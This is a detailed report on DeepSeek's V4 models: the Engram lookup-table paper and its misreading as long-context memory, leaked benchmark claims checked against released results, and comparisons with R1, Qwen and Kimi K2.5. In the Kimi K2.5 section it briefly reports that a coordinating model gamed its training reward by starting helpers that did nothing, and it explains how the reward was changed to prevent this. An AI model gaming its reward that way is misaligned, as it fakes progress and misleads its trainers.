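The role of the separate streams is also unclear. *Ablate and Rescue* introduced the first open-source language model with mHC so that researchers could interfere with individual streams and see what information each one carries. V4's open weights now allow the same kind of experiment on a much larger model.

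## The Engram paper of January 2026

On 12 January 2026, twelve days after the mHC paper, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University released a paper on Engram, a lookup table built into a language model. Liang Wenfeng was again the last listed author, and by the next day the trade press was presenting the paper as news about V4. But DeepSeek left Engram out of V4 and first used it in V4.1-Flash, in September.

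### Why a language model might need a table

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) argues that language models waste computation rebuilding things that never change. Its example, taken from earlier research, is how a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model's vector for the last word describes a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it describes a royal title, and by layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It doesn't describe Diana until layer 6. The model repeats this work every time the phrase appears.

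A table could supply the result much earlier. Before neural networks, language models used tables that recorded how often each word or token followed a given n-gram, which is a run of *n* words or tokens. Engram stores vectors for n-grams instead of counts, and training adjusts those vectors along with the rest of the model.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", with one token for each word. Engram first converts the tokens to a standard form, so that "Wales" and "wales" count as the same token. This shrinks V3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. Engram then takes the last two tokens, "of wales", and the last three, "princess of wales".

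Engram can't keep a separate row for every possible sequence, because the remaining 99,000 or so tokens can form nearly a quadrillion sequences of three. Instead, it uses hashing, fixed arithmetic that turns any sequence into a row number. Two sequences sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight different hashes, called heads, each with its own table.

In a toy version with two heads, "princess", "of" and "wales" have the ID numbers 5, 2 and 9, and the words of "Bank of England" have 8, 2 and 4. The first head multiplies a phrase's three IDs by 3, 5 and 7, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 13, the number of rows in its table. The second does the same with 2, 3 and 4 and a table of 17 rows.

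| Phrase | Sum in head 1 | Row in head 1 | Sum in head 2 | Row in head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess of Wales | 88 | 10 | 52 | 1 |
| Bank of England | 62 | 10 | 38 | 4 |

The phrases collide in the first head but not in the second, so the model can still tell them apart. The real hash is slightly different, and the real tables are far larger.

With eight heads for pairs and eight for triples, Engram fetches 16 short vectors and joins them into one long vector, *e*. This vector is the same wherever the phrase appears, so Engram uses the context to decide how much of it to let through:

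α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W₁e) / √d ), output = α · W₂e

Here *h* is the token's current vector inside the model, *d* is its length, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The norm function puts vectors on a common scale, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the match inside the brackets is 3, the gate α lets through 95% of the vector, and if it is −3, only 5%. A low gate is useful when "Princess of Wales" is the name of a pub, or when a row mostly reflects some other phrase that shares it. The gate only scales the vector, so later layers have to use the rest of the text to determine whether the phrase refers to Diana or to Catherine, who holds the title now.

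A small step blends in the results from a few earlier tokens. Engram then adds its output to the token's vector, and the layer's attention and experts run as usual. The models in the experiments also had mHC's four streams, each with its own gate.

Cheng and colleagues found gates that opened at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales", and at the end of Chinese idioms and names. They picked the clearest of the eight gates for each token, and said not all the gates followed an understandable pattern.

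### Dividing parameters between experts and memory

In a mixture of experts, most parameters sit idle on any given token. The rows of a lookup table are mostly idle too, so a designer can swap experts for rows without changing the model's size or the computation per token. If ρ is the experts' share of the idle parameters, then

parameters in the table = (1 − ρ) × (total parameters − active parameters)

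Cheng and colleagues trained models at two sizes, 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, varying only ρ within each size. In the best models at both sizes, the table held 20–25% of the idle parameters. At the larger size, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which means the model assigned about 1.4% more probability to the correct next token on average. Removing more experts raised the loss again, because a table can't reason about context. Even so, a model with 43 experts and a large table did about as well as one with 99 experts and no table.

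The researchers also kept a small model fixed and enlarged its table from 258,000 rows to 10 million. The loss fell steadily over the whole range, although the largest table had about four times as many parameters as the model itself.

### Results at equal size

Cheng and colleagues trained three models for the main comparison. The first was a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion parameters. The second was the same size, but a 5.7-billion-parameter table replaced 17 of the 72 routed experts. The third had a much larger table, which brought its total to 39.5 billion parameters. All three used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

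| Test | No table | Table, same size | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about less famous subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
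| MBPP (basic Python programs) | 46.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0 points. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

The table of fixed phrases helped more with reasoning than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues think the table does work that the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers for harder problems. When they compared the internal vectors of the two equal-sized models, layer 5 of the one with Engram most resembled about layer 12 of the other.

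The coding results were weak evidence about V4's coding ability. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the three-point gain was about five problems, and most of it disappeared with the larger table. On MBPP, the model with the larger table did slightly worse than the one with no table. The researchers attributed such reversals to too little training, which is possible, since the larger model's advantage in loss was still growing when training stopped.

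The researchers also switched the table off in a trained model. The model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on C3, a reading test in which the answers are in the text. It had clearly learned to store facts in the table. But a model trained without a table can store most of those facts elsewhere, since it scores only slightly lower on TriviaQA.

### Longer texts and cheaper memory

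Cheng and colleagues then trained the equal-sized models to handle texts of 32,768 tokens. In one test, the model has to find more than one of several facts hidden in a long text. Engram raised the score on this test from 84.2 to 97.0. It also raised the score from 77.0 to 89.0 on a test in which the model has to follow a chain of variables, such as x = 5, y = x and z = y, through a long text.

The model with Engram was slightly better overall, which could have explained these gains. The researchers therefore tested an earlier copy of it, from the point in training when its loss equalled that of the finished model without a table. That copy still scored 97.0 and 87.2. They suggest that the table handles some of the work on neighbouring words, leaving attention freer to deal with distant ones. Perplexity on long code files, a measure of the model's uncertainty when predicting them, fell only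 slightly, from 2.49 to 2.44.

Engram's table can also be kept in the computer's ordinary memory instead of the expensive memory on the graphics chips. The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can work them out in advance and fetch the rows while the first layer is still running. It can't fetch experts this early, because the router chooses them using the previous layer's output.

In a speed test, a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1.9% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%. Neither model used experts, and both ran simplified software on texts of at most 1,024 tokens. The result was promising, but these conditions differed considerably from those Engram would face in a product like V4.

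### How Engram became V4's million-token memory

Li's *DeepSeek V4 update*, published in the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia on 13 January, said that many people saw the Engram paper as an early look at V4's architecture. Introl's *DeepSeek's Engram Separates Memory from Reasoning in LLM Architecture Breakthrough* said that the paper and its code suggested Engram would underpin V4. Wilson's *DeepSeek V4 Explained*, a post on a site for programmers, stated as fact that V4 was built on Engram, and described the model in the present tense before anyone outside DeepSeek could use it.

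Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move*, from around the start of March, argued more carefully that DeepSeek had spent years making different parts of its models sparse, so that each token used only a fraction of them, and that Engram was the natural next step. This was a good reading of the company's direction. The piece also reported references to Engram throughout the MODEL1 code, an unlikely place for a module that works outside attention.

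Several of these pages also described Engram's function differently from the paper. Introl's article on V4's launch said that Engram enabled "efficient retrieval from contexts exceeding one million tokens", and gaga.art said it let V4 handle entire codebases at once. The marketing company Digital Applied went furthest, writing on 14 February in a guide also called *DeepSeek V4* that the model would remember earlier tokens through hash lookups instead of attention, so that a million tokens would cost about as much to process as 128,000.

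Engram can't retrieve information from earlier in a prompt. It uses the last two or three tokens to fetch vectors that were fixed during training. If the third file in a prompt sets a discount to 0.15, the table doesn't contain that value, and the model needs attention to find it again. The paper describes lookups as taking constant time, meaning that they take equally long in a small table and a huge one. This description doesn't concern the length of the prompt.

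The mistake is easy to trace, because the paper discusses memory, retrieval and better scores on long texts. Someone who had also heard the rumour of a million-token window could connect these without noticing that the experiments stopped at 32,768 tokens. Digital Applied seems not to have read DeepSeek's papers closely, since it expanded mHC as "Modified Hopfield Continuum". Its forecast that long prompts would become much cheaper was roughly right, but the saving came from V4's compressed attention.

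### V4 without Engram

The design described in *DeepSeek V4* has no Engram module. *DeepSeek V4* cites the January paper only at the end, where DeepSeek says it will explore "more sparse embedding modules" in future models. This phrase almost certainly refers to Engram, because Cheng and colleagues renamed the module Deep Sparse Embedding in the version of their paper for a 2026 computational linguistics conference.

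Some websites still said that V4 used Engram after the model was released without it. *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*, an outsider's summary, lists Engram as one of V4's innovations, and *DeepSeek-V4 Deep Dive* calls V4 the first flagship model to use it. Others noticed the omission. According to PulseAugur's *DeepSeek's V4 model omits Engram memory module, sparking debate and new research*, a Chinese article called it V4's biggest regret.

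DeepSeek has not explained why it left Engram out of V4, but the most likely reason is timing. Engram's parameters take the place of experts, so the company would ideally decide whether to use it before pre-training, and staff were already testing a version of V4 when the paper came out. DeepSeek was also trying to limit the risk of a design that already had several new parts.

The mHC and Engram papers came out within two weeks of each other, so an outsider couldn't have told from timing alone that V4 would use mHC but not Engram. The papers' contents offered better clues. The mHC researchers had already prepared their method for very large models, while the Engram paper called its work a "preliminary exploration", and its largest model had 39.5 billion parameters. Every model in the Engram paper's main comparison, including the one without Engram, used mHC with four streams, which could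 have told a reader more about V4 than the tests of Engram itself.

### Engram in V4.1-Flash

Other researchers were working on the idea before DeepSeek put it in a product. In March, *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposed storing Engram's tables in memory shared by several machines. In May, a separate group, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), proposed an offline alternative to the learned tables in *Memory Grafting*.

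V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram. DeepSeek split the Engram parameters evenly between the second and fifteenth layers (1 and 14, counting from zero), the same positions as in the January paper's main experiment. In smaller tests for that paper, a single table worked best in the second layer, where the model has processed enough context to set the gate but has not yet done the computation the table is meant to save. Splitting the table between an early layer and a later one worked slightly better. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek says it chose the two layers to balance memory use across the chips during training.

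Each of the two modules looks up the last two, three and four tokens, with eight heads for each length. Each head has a table of about 16 million rows, and a row holds 256 numbers. The total is therefore

2 modules × 3 lengths × 8 heads × 16 million rows × 256 numbers ≈ 197 billion

which agrees with DeepSeek's figure. For each token, the model reads 48 of these rows, or about 12 kilobytes.

DeepSeek added sequences of four tokens. These had made results slightly worse in the January tests, probably because they took space from shorter, more common phrases, but the researchers thought they might help in a bigger table. DeepSeek also dropped the step that blended in earlier tokens, since it added little and complicated the software, and changed the training method for the tables because the old one needed too much memory.

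DeepSeek seems to have followed the January paper's advice on table size. V4.1-Flash uses up to 16 billion of its main network's parameters per token, which leaves 536 billion idle. Engram adds another 196 billion, or about 27% of the combined idle total. That share is close to the 26% in the January paper's main model and just above the paper's best range of 20–25%.

Storing Engram's tables in ordinary memory also works in practice. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* gives their size as 189 gibibytes, or about 203 gigabytes. When LMSYS moved them there from four Nvidia chips, the system had room for 36% more KV cache, the cache that attention reads, and ran at a similar speed. All 28 test answers stayed the same. Engram can therefore help a service handle long prompts by leaving more room on the chips for this cache. During reinforcement learning, however, DeepSeek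 keeps the tables on the graphics chips because ordinary memory might run out.

How much Engram improves V4.1-Flash's answers is unknown. DeepSeek published no comparison with a version that lacks it, only scores for the base models of V4 and V4.1:

| Test of the base model | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 86.9 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
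| HumanEval (short functions) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| LongBench-V2 (questions on long documents) | 44.7 | 45.2 | 51.5 |

V4.1-Flash scored 12 points higher than V4-Flash on factual questions, where a table of stored knowledge should help. But its main network is also nearly twice as large, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, with better data. Either change could account for the gain. On long documents, V4.1-Flash barely beat V4-Flash, although its much smaller cache may have held it back. Switching off the tables in the open weights wouldn't show whether they caused the gain, because the model learned to depend on them. The January paper's experiment with equal-sized models is still the best evidence that Engram helps, but those models were a small fraction of V4.1-Flash's size.

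### Reading papers as forecasts

People predicted that DeepSeek would use Engram in V4, but the company used it in V4.1-Flash instead. V4 came out 102 days after the paper, and V4.1-Flash came out 241 days after it. Counting V4.1 as a kind of V4 would not make the prediction correct, because the January and February articles were about a model expected within weeks.

DeepSeek's earlier work on sparse attention followed a similar course. Its "native sparse attention" paper of February 2025 combined compressed summaries of the text, a selection of detailed entries, and a window of recent tokens. The next model with sparse attention, V3.2-Exp, kept only the idea of selecting entries, but all three returned in a different form in V4, 14 months after the paper.

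A research paper is therefore better evidence of what DeepSeek will try than of when customers will be able to use it. A company can publish a method once it works in a small model, but before the method can go into a flagship model, it must work at full size, alongside every other change, by the time a very expensive training run begins. A method that is not ready by then has to wait for the next run. Someone writing in January could reasonably have given Engram a good chance of appearing in a DeepSeek model within a year, and a much lower chance of appearing in V4. The forecast would have needed the one-year limit, because a prediction that DeepSeek would eventually use Engram could never have been proved wrong.

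## Anonymous leaks about V4's size, scores and features

Many claims about V4 came from screenshots, deleted posts and websites that gave no source. These claims covered details that The Information's January report had left out, such as V4's size, price and exact scores. They were harder to judge than the mHC and Engram papers, which had named authors and published experiments.

The table gives the earliest known date for each claim, though some may be older.

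| Claim | Date | Source | Outcome | Could outsiders check it before the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-January | Screenshot from a Discord chat | Narrowly wrong: 80.6% | No |
| 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-February | Deleted Reddit post and a screenshot on X | Wrong: 80.6% | Not this score, but another in the same image |
| 98% on HumanEval | By 5 February | Blog citing a DeepSeek report | Unconfirmed: DeepSeek's 76.8% is for the base model | Yes: the cited report did not exist |
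| 1 trillion parameters, 32 or 37 billion active | By 5 February | Unsigned posts | Wrong: 1.6 trillion and 49 billion | No |
| Runs on one or two gaming graphics cards | By 5 February | Blog calculations | Wrong | Yes, by arithmetic |
| One-million-token context | January | Various websites | Right | Yes, from 11 February |
| $0.10 to $0.30 per million tokens | By 5 February | Unsigned posts | Far too low for V4-Pro, close for V4-Flash | No |
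| A smaller "V4 Lite" of about 200 billion parameters | February to March | Unsigned posts | Partly right: V4-Flash has 284 billion | No |
| Image and video abilities | February to March | The Financial Times's unnamed sources, then unsigned posts | Wrong: text only | No |
| The anonymous model Hunter Alpha is V4 | From 11 March | Users' guesses | Wrong: it was Xiaomi's | Only once Xiaomi identified it |

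### Where the 83.7% came from

The claim did not at first include a score for V4. In a 5 February post also titled *DeepSeek V4*, Hanks, an engineer writing for the coding tool Verdent, described a screenshot from the chat service Discord that a colleague had sent about three weeks earlier. It claimed that V4 beat Claude "at 80.9% SWE-bench", which was Claude Opus 4.5's published score. Anyone who had read that V4 beat Claude in internal tests could have looked up Claude's result and written the Discord post.

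The figure of 83.7% appeared in mid-February. The coding-tool company Kilo Code, in a post called *DeepSeek V4*, traced it to a since-deleted Reddit post and to the X account @bridgemindai. According to Overchat AI's *DeepSeek 4* (2026), the leak put V4 ahead of GPT-5.2 at 80.0%, Gemini 3.0 Pro at 76.2% and V3.2 at 73.1%. Those three scores were real and public, so a forger would have needed to invent only V4's. The leak also gave V4 99.4% on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, 88.4% on a set of olympiad questions called IMOAnswerBench, and 23.5% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

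### Who doubted it, and why

X users added a note to the image saying that an AIME score of 99.4% was impossible. According to AI Insight Log, they argued that the two highest possible scores were 119 out of 120 (99.2%) and 120 out of 120. The AIME has 30 questions a year, in two papers of 15, so a total of 120 presumably means four attempts at each question.

This objection isn't conclusive, because a company can choose how many attempts to average. With six attempts at each question and one mistake, a model would score 179 out of 180, which is 99.4%. A single run also can't score 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, so the nearest possible scores are 83.6% and 83.8%. Opus 4.5's 80.9%, which is accepted as genuine, isn't possible in a single run either.

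The FrontierMath score was much harder to explain. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, describes the hardest part as 50 problems, the toughest of which would take a specialist several days. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, replied to the screenshot that V4 had not been evaluated. AI Insight Log's account of his reply says that only OpenAI and DeepSeek have access to the problems, but "DeepSeek" is probably a mistake for "Epoch". According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an analysis of earlier results, OpenAI has access to 28 of 48 problems and Epoch holds back the other 20.

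DeepSeek therefore had no obvious way to produce that score, however good its model was. The 23.5% figure is also odd because one run on 48 problems can give 22.9% or 25.0% but nothing in between, so getting 23.5% would take an average of at least seven runs. Since this score was almost certainly invented, there was little reason to trust the others in the image.

Fake charts of this kind are easy to make. OOMOL's *Prompt Gallery* has an image-generator prompt for a technical report page with six bar charts and a caption announcing DeepSeek-V4's state-of-the-art results. Users can change the model names. The default rivals include Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't in the February leak, so this prompt probably wasn't the leak's source.

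### How the figure outlived the doubts

AI Insight Log concluded that the 83.7% figure was probably false. In late February, Kilo Code suspected that many of the circulating numbers were made up, but listed this one as "plausible but unverified" and noted DeepSeek's good record on benchmarks.

On 16 March, *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent's new Hunyuan model to launch in April* (Gülen, 2026) attributed the score to "internal leaks", without mentioning that it came from a post on X or that Epoch's director had rejected part of it. The article said that the score might put V4 ahead of Claude 3.5 and GPT-5, but the leak had compared V4 with GPT-5.2, and Claude 3.5 was by then a very old model.

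Overchat AI, which sells access to AI models, still featured the score on a page it updated on 19 April, five days before the release. It dated the leak to 1 April, about six weeks after it appeared, making it look recent. Overchat warned that the image was probably at least partly fabricated, but called the 83.7% its "most plausible single data point" and listed it among the key takeaways, next to an invitation to join a waiting list for V4. Overchat had also made the rumour seem more credible in February, when AI Insight Log noted that the company's placeholder page for V4 and the screenshot pointed to the same release date, though both could have copied the date from the news.

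Another score changed as people repeated it. The February leak claimed that V4 scored about 90% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. *DeepSeek V4 Leak* (2026), an unsigned article, reported this as "90% accuracy in human evaluations", as though people had graded the answers.

### Why a close guess proves little

V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's tests, 3.1 points below the leaked figure. SemiAnalysis lists its IMOAnswerBench score as 89.8%, 1.4 points above the leaked one. In hindsight, these small gaps could suggest that the leaker had seen real results.

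But a forger had only a narrow range of believable scores to choose from. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, pointed out that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The forger therefore needed a score above 80.9% to make V4 the best model. OpenAI also examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is roughly one problem in six across the whole benchmark, so a score far above the mid-80s would have looked suspicious.

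If a forger had picked a score at random between 81.0% and 86.0%, in steps of 0.1 points, 28 of the 51 possible scores would have been at least as close to 80.6% as 83.7% is. An invented score would therefore be this close about 55% of the time. Even if a genuine leak were certain to be this close, the match would less than double the odds that the screenshot was real. The FrontierMath score is much stronger evidence against the screenshot.

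The leaked score is also doubtful because it is higher than the released model's. DeepSeek kept training V4 after February, so a genuine 83.7% would mean that the model got worse by about 15 problems while DeepSeek was trying to improve it. A change in the company's testing software or settings could explain the drop, and CAISI measured only 74% with its own set-up. Still, the simplest explanation is that someone made up a number slightly higher than Claude's.

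### Parameter counts and gaming cards

The leaks usually put V4's size at one trillion total parameters. Hanks and Overchat AI both said 37 billion were active for each token, while Digital Applied said 32 billion. Neither V4-Pro nor V4-Flash matches these figures, and no one is on record as their original source. V3 also has 37 billion active parameters, which suggests that someone started with V3 and guessed a larger total.

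Outsiders couldn't have checked V4's parameter count before DeepSeek published the files, but they could have checked claims about the hardware needed to run it. Hanks rated it "technically feasible" to run V4 on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, assuming 671 billion parameters stored in four bits each. A model that size takes up about 336 gigabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes of memory. The rumoured trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes. In April, Overchat AI was still suggesting one RTX 5090 or two of the older RTX 4090s.

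The mistake may have come from counting only the active parameters. At four bits each, 37 billion parameters would take up 18.5 gigabytes and fit on the card. But the router chooses different experts for each token, so the computer has to keep all the experts available. An owner could store most of the model in ordinary memory, but answers would be very slow. Even V4-Flash needs about 142 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

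### The million-token test in DeepSeek's app

The most successful leak was the claim that V4 would have a one-million-token context window. It was also the only major leak that DeepSeek backed up before the release. Websites had been repeating the claim since January. On 11 February, DeepSeek began a "grey test", a trial with some of its users, on its website and in its app. An official assistant in DeepSeek's developer group said that the company was testing a "new long-text model structure" with a million-token window, according to AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service*. The paid API still served V3.2, with a 128,000-token window. By 14 February, a headline in Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026) mentioned the longer window.

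Users could then try it themselves. In *DeepSeek Million-Token Window*, one researcher described a single project of several thousand conversational turns that came close to the limit.

It is less clear whether the model in the app was V4. BestHub's *DeepSeek’s New Model V4* treated it as V4 but noted that it handled only text. Longport's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* asked the chatbot and got the reply that it was probably not V4 and was more likely the last of the V3 series or a final trial version. This reply is poor evidence either way, because a language model cannot inspect its own files and can usually give its name correctly only if its developers put the name in the training data or in hidden instructions.

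The test model was probably an early version of V4, although DeepSeek has not confirmed this. DeepSeek said the model had a new structure, which V4 has, along with a million-token window. V3.2 with a larger window would not have been a new structure.

An unsigned leak offers weak support. daily.dev summarised a post about an update to DeepSeek's API, which some people took for the launch of V4, although the documentation showed that the API was still running V3.2. The post also mentioned screenshots, supposedly from DeepSeek staff, suggesting that the API used a larger base model than the app. V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, so the API's model would be larger if the app was testing an early version of V4-Flash, but not if it was testing V4-Pro.

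### Images, video and prices

The Financial Times and, according to Gülen, Whale Lab had reported that V4 could generate images and video. Unsigned posts repeated the claim, sometimes in a different form. *DeepSeek V4 Leak* referred to "processing" images and video, which might mean only that the model could accept a photograph and answer questions about it. The models released in April could neither generate nor process images or video. In its technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, the company said it was still working on multimodal abilities, so the rumour may have reflected research that was not ready for release.

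Most of the leaked prices didn't specify whether they were for input or output tokens, and the two can differ several times over. Kilo Code relayed a price of $0.27 per million tokens. Hanks used the same number in a cost estimate and labelled it an assumption based on V3, so the leaked price may just have been DeepSeek's old one. V4-Pro launched at $3.48 per million output tokens, about 13 times as much. On 13 August, after a large cut, DeepSeek was still charging 3 yuan, or roughly $0.43, per million tokens of uncached input to V4-Pro. The rumours were about the flagship, but $0.27 nearly matches the output price of V4-Flash, which handyai listed at $0.28, with uncached input at $0.14.

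Hanks traced the lowest price, $0.10, and the 98% HumanEval score to blogs with no real source. One blog cited official DeepSeek technical reports from February 2026, but Hanks, writing on 5 February, checked DeepSeek's publications and found that no such reports existed.

### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It was free, and its listing didn't include the developer's name. It had a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, and its training data ran to May 2025, the same cutoff as the model in DeepSeek's app. Many users decided that DeepSeek was quietly testing V4.

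A week later Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, said the model was its own. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* quotes the company as calling it an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro". OpenRouter now describes it in much the same way on its *Hunter Alpha* page. The model did have an indirect link to DeepSeek, because Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, used to be a researcher there, as RTHK (2026) reported.

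Users who identified Hunter Alpha as V4 relied on earlier leaks, which had given V4 a trillion parameters, the same size as Hunter Alpha. That figure would have given anyone who knew V4-Pro's true size a reason to doubt that Hunter Alpha was the flagship. The million-token window was better evidence, because DeepSeek had confirmed it was testing one, but other companies were also building models with long windows.

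### What the leaks missed

The leaks mostly covered ideas that DeepSeek had already published, such as Engram, mHC and sparse attention. They did not mention that V4 would merge tokens in its cache.

The leaks also missed Muon, the method DeepSeek used to update most of V4's parameters during training. Muon evens out each update to a matrix of parameters so that a few directions do not dominate. DeepSeek chose it for faster and more stable training. Other researchers had published the method by 2025, so an outsider could have guessed that DeepSeek would use it.

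None of the leaks mentioned the more than ten specialist models that DeepSeek would merge into one. Overchat AI correctly expected one model to handle both quick answers and long reasoning, but V3.1 had done that since August 2025.

The leaks mentioned 4-bit numbers only as a way for users to shrink V4 after its release. DeepSeek instead released V4 with the experts' parameters already stored in four bits, half the space of V3's eight-bit format. It included the rounding in V4's post-training so that the model could adapt to the lost precision. On current chips, the calculations run no faster than with eight-bit parameters, but DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make them a third more efficient.

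Rumours had partly anticipated the two-model line-up. In February, Kilo Code mentioned a "V4 Lite" and a drawing of an Xbox controller that it had supposedly produced in 54 lines of code. Gülen reported that V4 Lite had briefly appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March, and *DeepSeek V4 Leak* called it "out", though DeepSeek released no model that month. The rumours were right that DeepSeek was preparing a smaller model, but they got its name wrong and understated its size by about 30%.

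## Comparisons with R1 and with Alibaba's and Moonshot's models

Before V4 came out, journalists and analysts often asked whether it would shock the markets as R1 had in January 2025. From late January 2026 they could also compare V4 with new models from two Chinese rivals, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. These models made the very high expectations set by R1 harder to meet.

### R1 and the fall in technology shares

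DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, nine days before the Lunar New Year. US technology shares fell a week later, on 27 January. Nvidia lost 17% of its value that day, or nearly $600 billion, which NBC DFW called the biggest one-day drop for any company in US history. The previous record, about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's, according to Neuron Makers' *DeepSeek Day*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% and that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%. DeepSeek's app, less than two weeks old, briefly topped the App Store.

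Nvidia's share price depended on how many chips investors expected AI companies to buy. If a Chinese company could match OpenAI with a small fraction of the usual computing power, the industry might need far fewer chips. But cheaper models could also attract so many more users that total demand for chips rose. On 27 January most investors seem to have feared that demand would fall. Gordon noted that the market later recovered.

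The main evidence of low cost was DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called a "joke of a budget". But DeepSeek had published that figure a month before the crash, and it didn't cover R1's own training, so it doesn't explain the crash by itself. With R1, DeepSeek also had a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's, and its open weights let outsiders test it. The Next Web wrote that outside tests broadly confirmed DeepSeek's claims within days, which may be one reason the market took a week to react.

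Investors were also unprepared. Baptista explained in a Reuters story that US technology shares were expensive, many people expected a few companies to keep dominating AI, and the strong results came from a relatively unknown startup.

R1 also overshadowed Moonshot, which released its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day. According to Leiphone's *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, Moonshot was spending more than 100 million yuan a month on advertising at one point in late 2024, but many of the new users soon left. R1 drew far more attention without a comparable campaign. By the end of 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was telling staff that the company would focus on agents and no longer try to have the most users. Gordon credits DeepSeek, along with Alibaba's earlier Qwen models, with encouraging several Chinese companies to release open models, so DeepSeek had helped create the competition V4 would face.

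### Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Kimi K2.5

Song reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance* that Alibaba released the model late on 26 January 2026. It has more than a trillion parameters, and Alibaba pre-trained it on 36 trillion tokens, according to Deep News' *Alibaba Officially Launches! Qwen's Most Powerful Model Has Arrived*. Alibaba kept the weights private.

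Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 followed on 27 January. Willison's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) described it as a new version of K2, a trillion-parameter open model released the previous July. Moonshot had trained K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, so K2.5 could read images as well as text. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Publishes Kimi K2.5 Under Modified MIT License* reports that it scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test.

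The table compares both models with V3.2, which was still DeepSeek's latest model. The companies reported their own coding scores, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | Over 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Weights | Open | Closed | Open |
| SWE-bench Verified (% resolved) | 73.1 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
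| LiveCodeBench v6 (% solved) | 80.8 | 85.9 | – |
| Artificial Analysis index, January 2026 | 42 | 40 | 47 |

Alibaba Cloud presented its model as comparable to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 19 tests, but it trailed GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 by about five points on software repair. The last row of the table comes from an independent test, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). V3.2 scored two points higher than Alibaba's model there, despite being almost two months older.

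In its announcement, Moonshot called Kimi K2.5 the strongest open model for coding. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had an internal coding benchmark, but it cited the results only to show that K2.5 was better than K2. Unlike V4-Pro, K2.5 got its best SWE-bench results with reasoning switched off.

K2.5's most unusual feature was the "agent swarm", in which one copy of the model divides a job among up to 100 helpers that work at the same time. Moonshot trained the coordinating model with a reward made up of three parts:

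reward = λ₁ · (helpers started) + λ₂ · (helpers' tasks finished) + (quality of the result)

Without the first part, the coordinator tended to do everything itself. With only the first and last parts, it could earn reward by starting helpers that achieved nothing, so the second part rewards finished work. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the result. It also measured a job's time by its longest branch. If the coordinator takes 5 steps and three helpers take 10, 12 and 20, the job counts as 25 steps instead of 47. Moonshot reported that a swarm could finish a job up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

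### A higher bar for V4

K2.5 overtook V3.2 as the strongest open model from China, so a modest improvement on V3.2 was no longer enough for V4 to lead the open models. V4 had to beat K2.5, and by a wide margin if it was to look like another R1.

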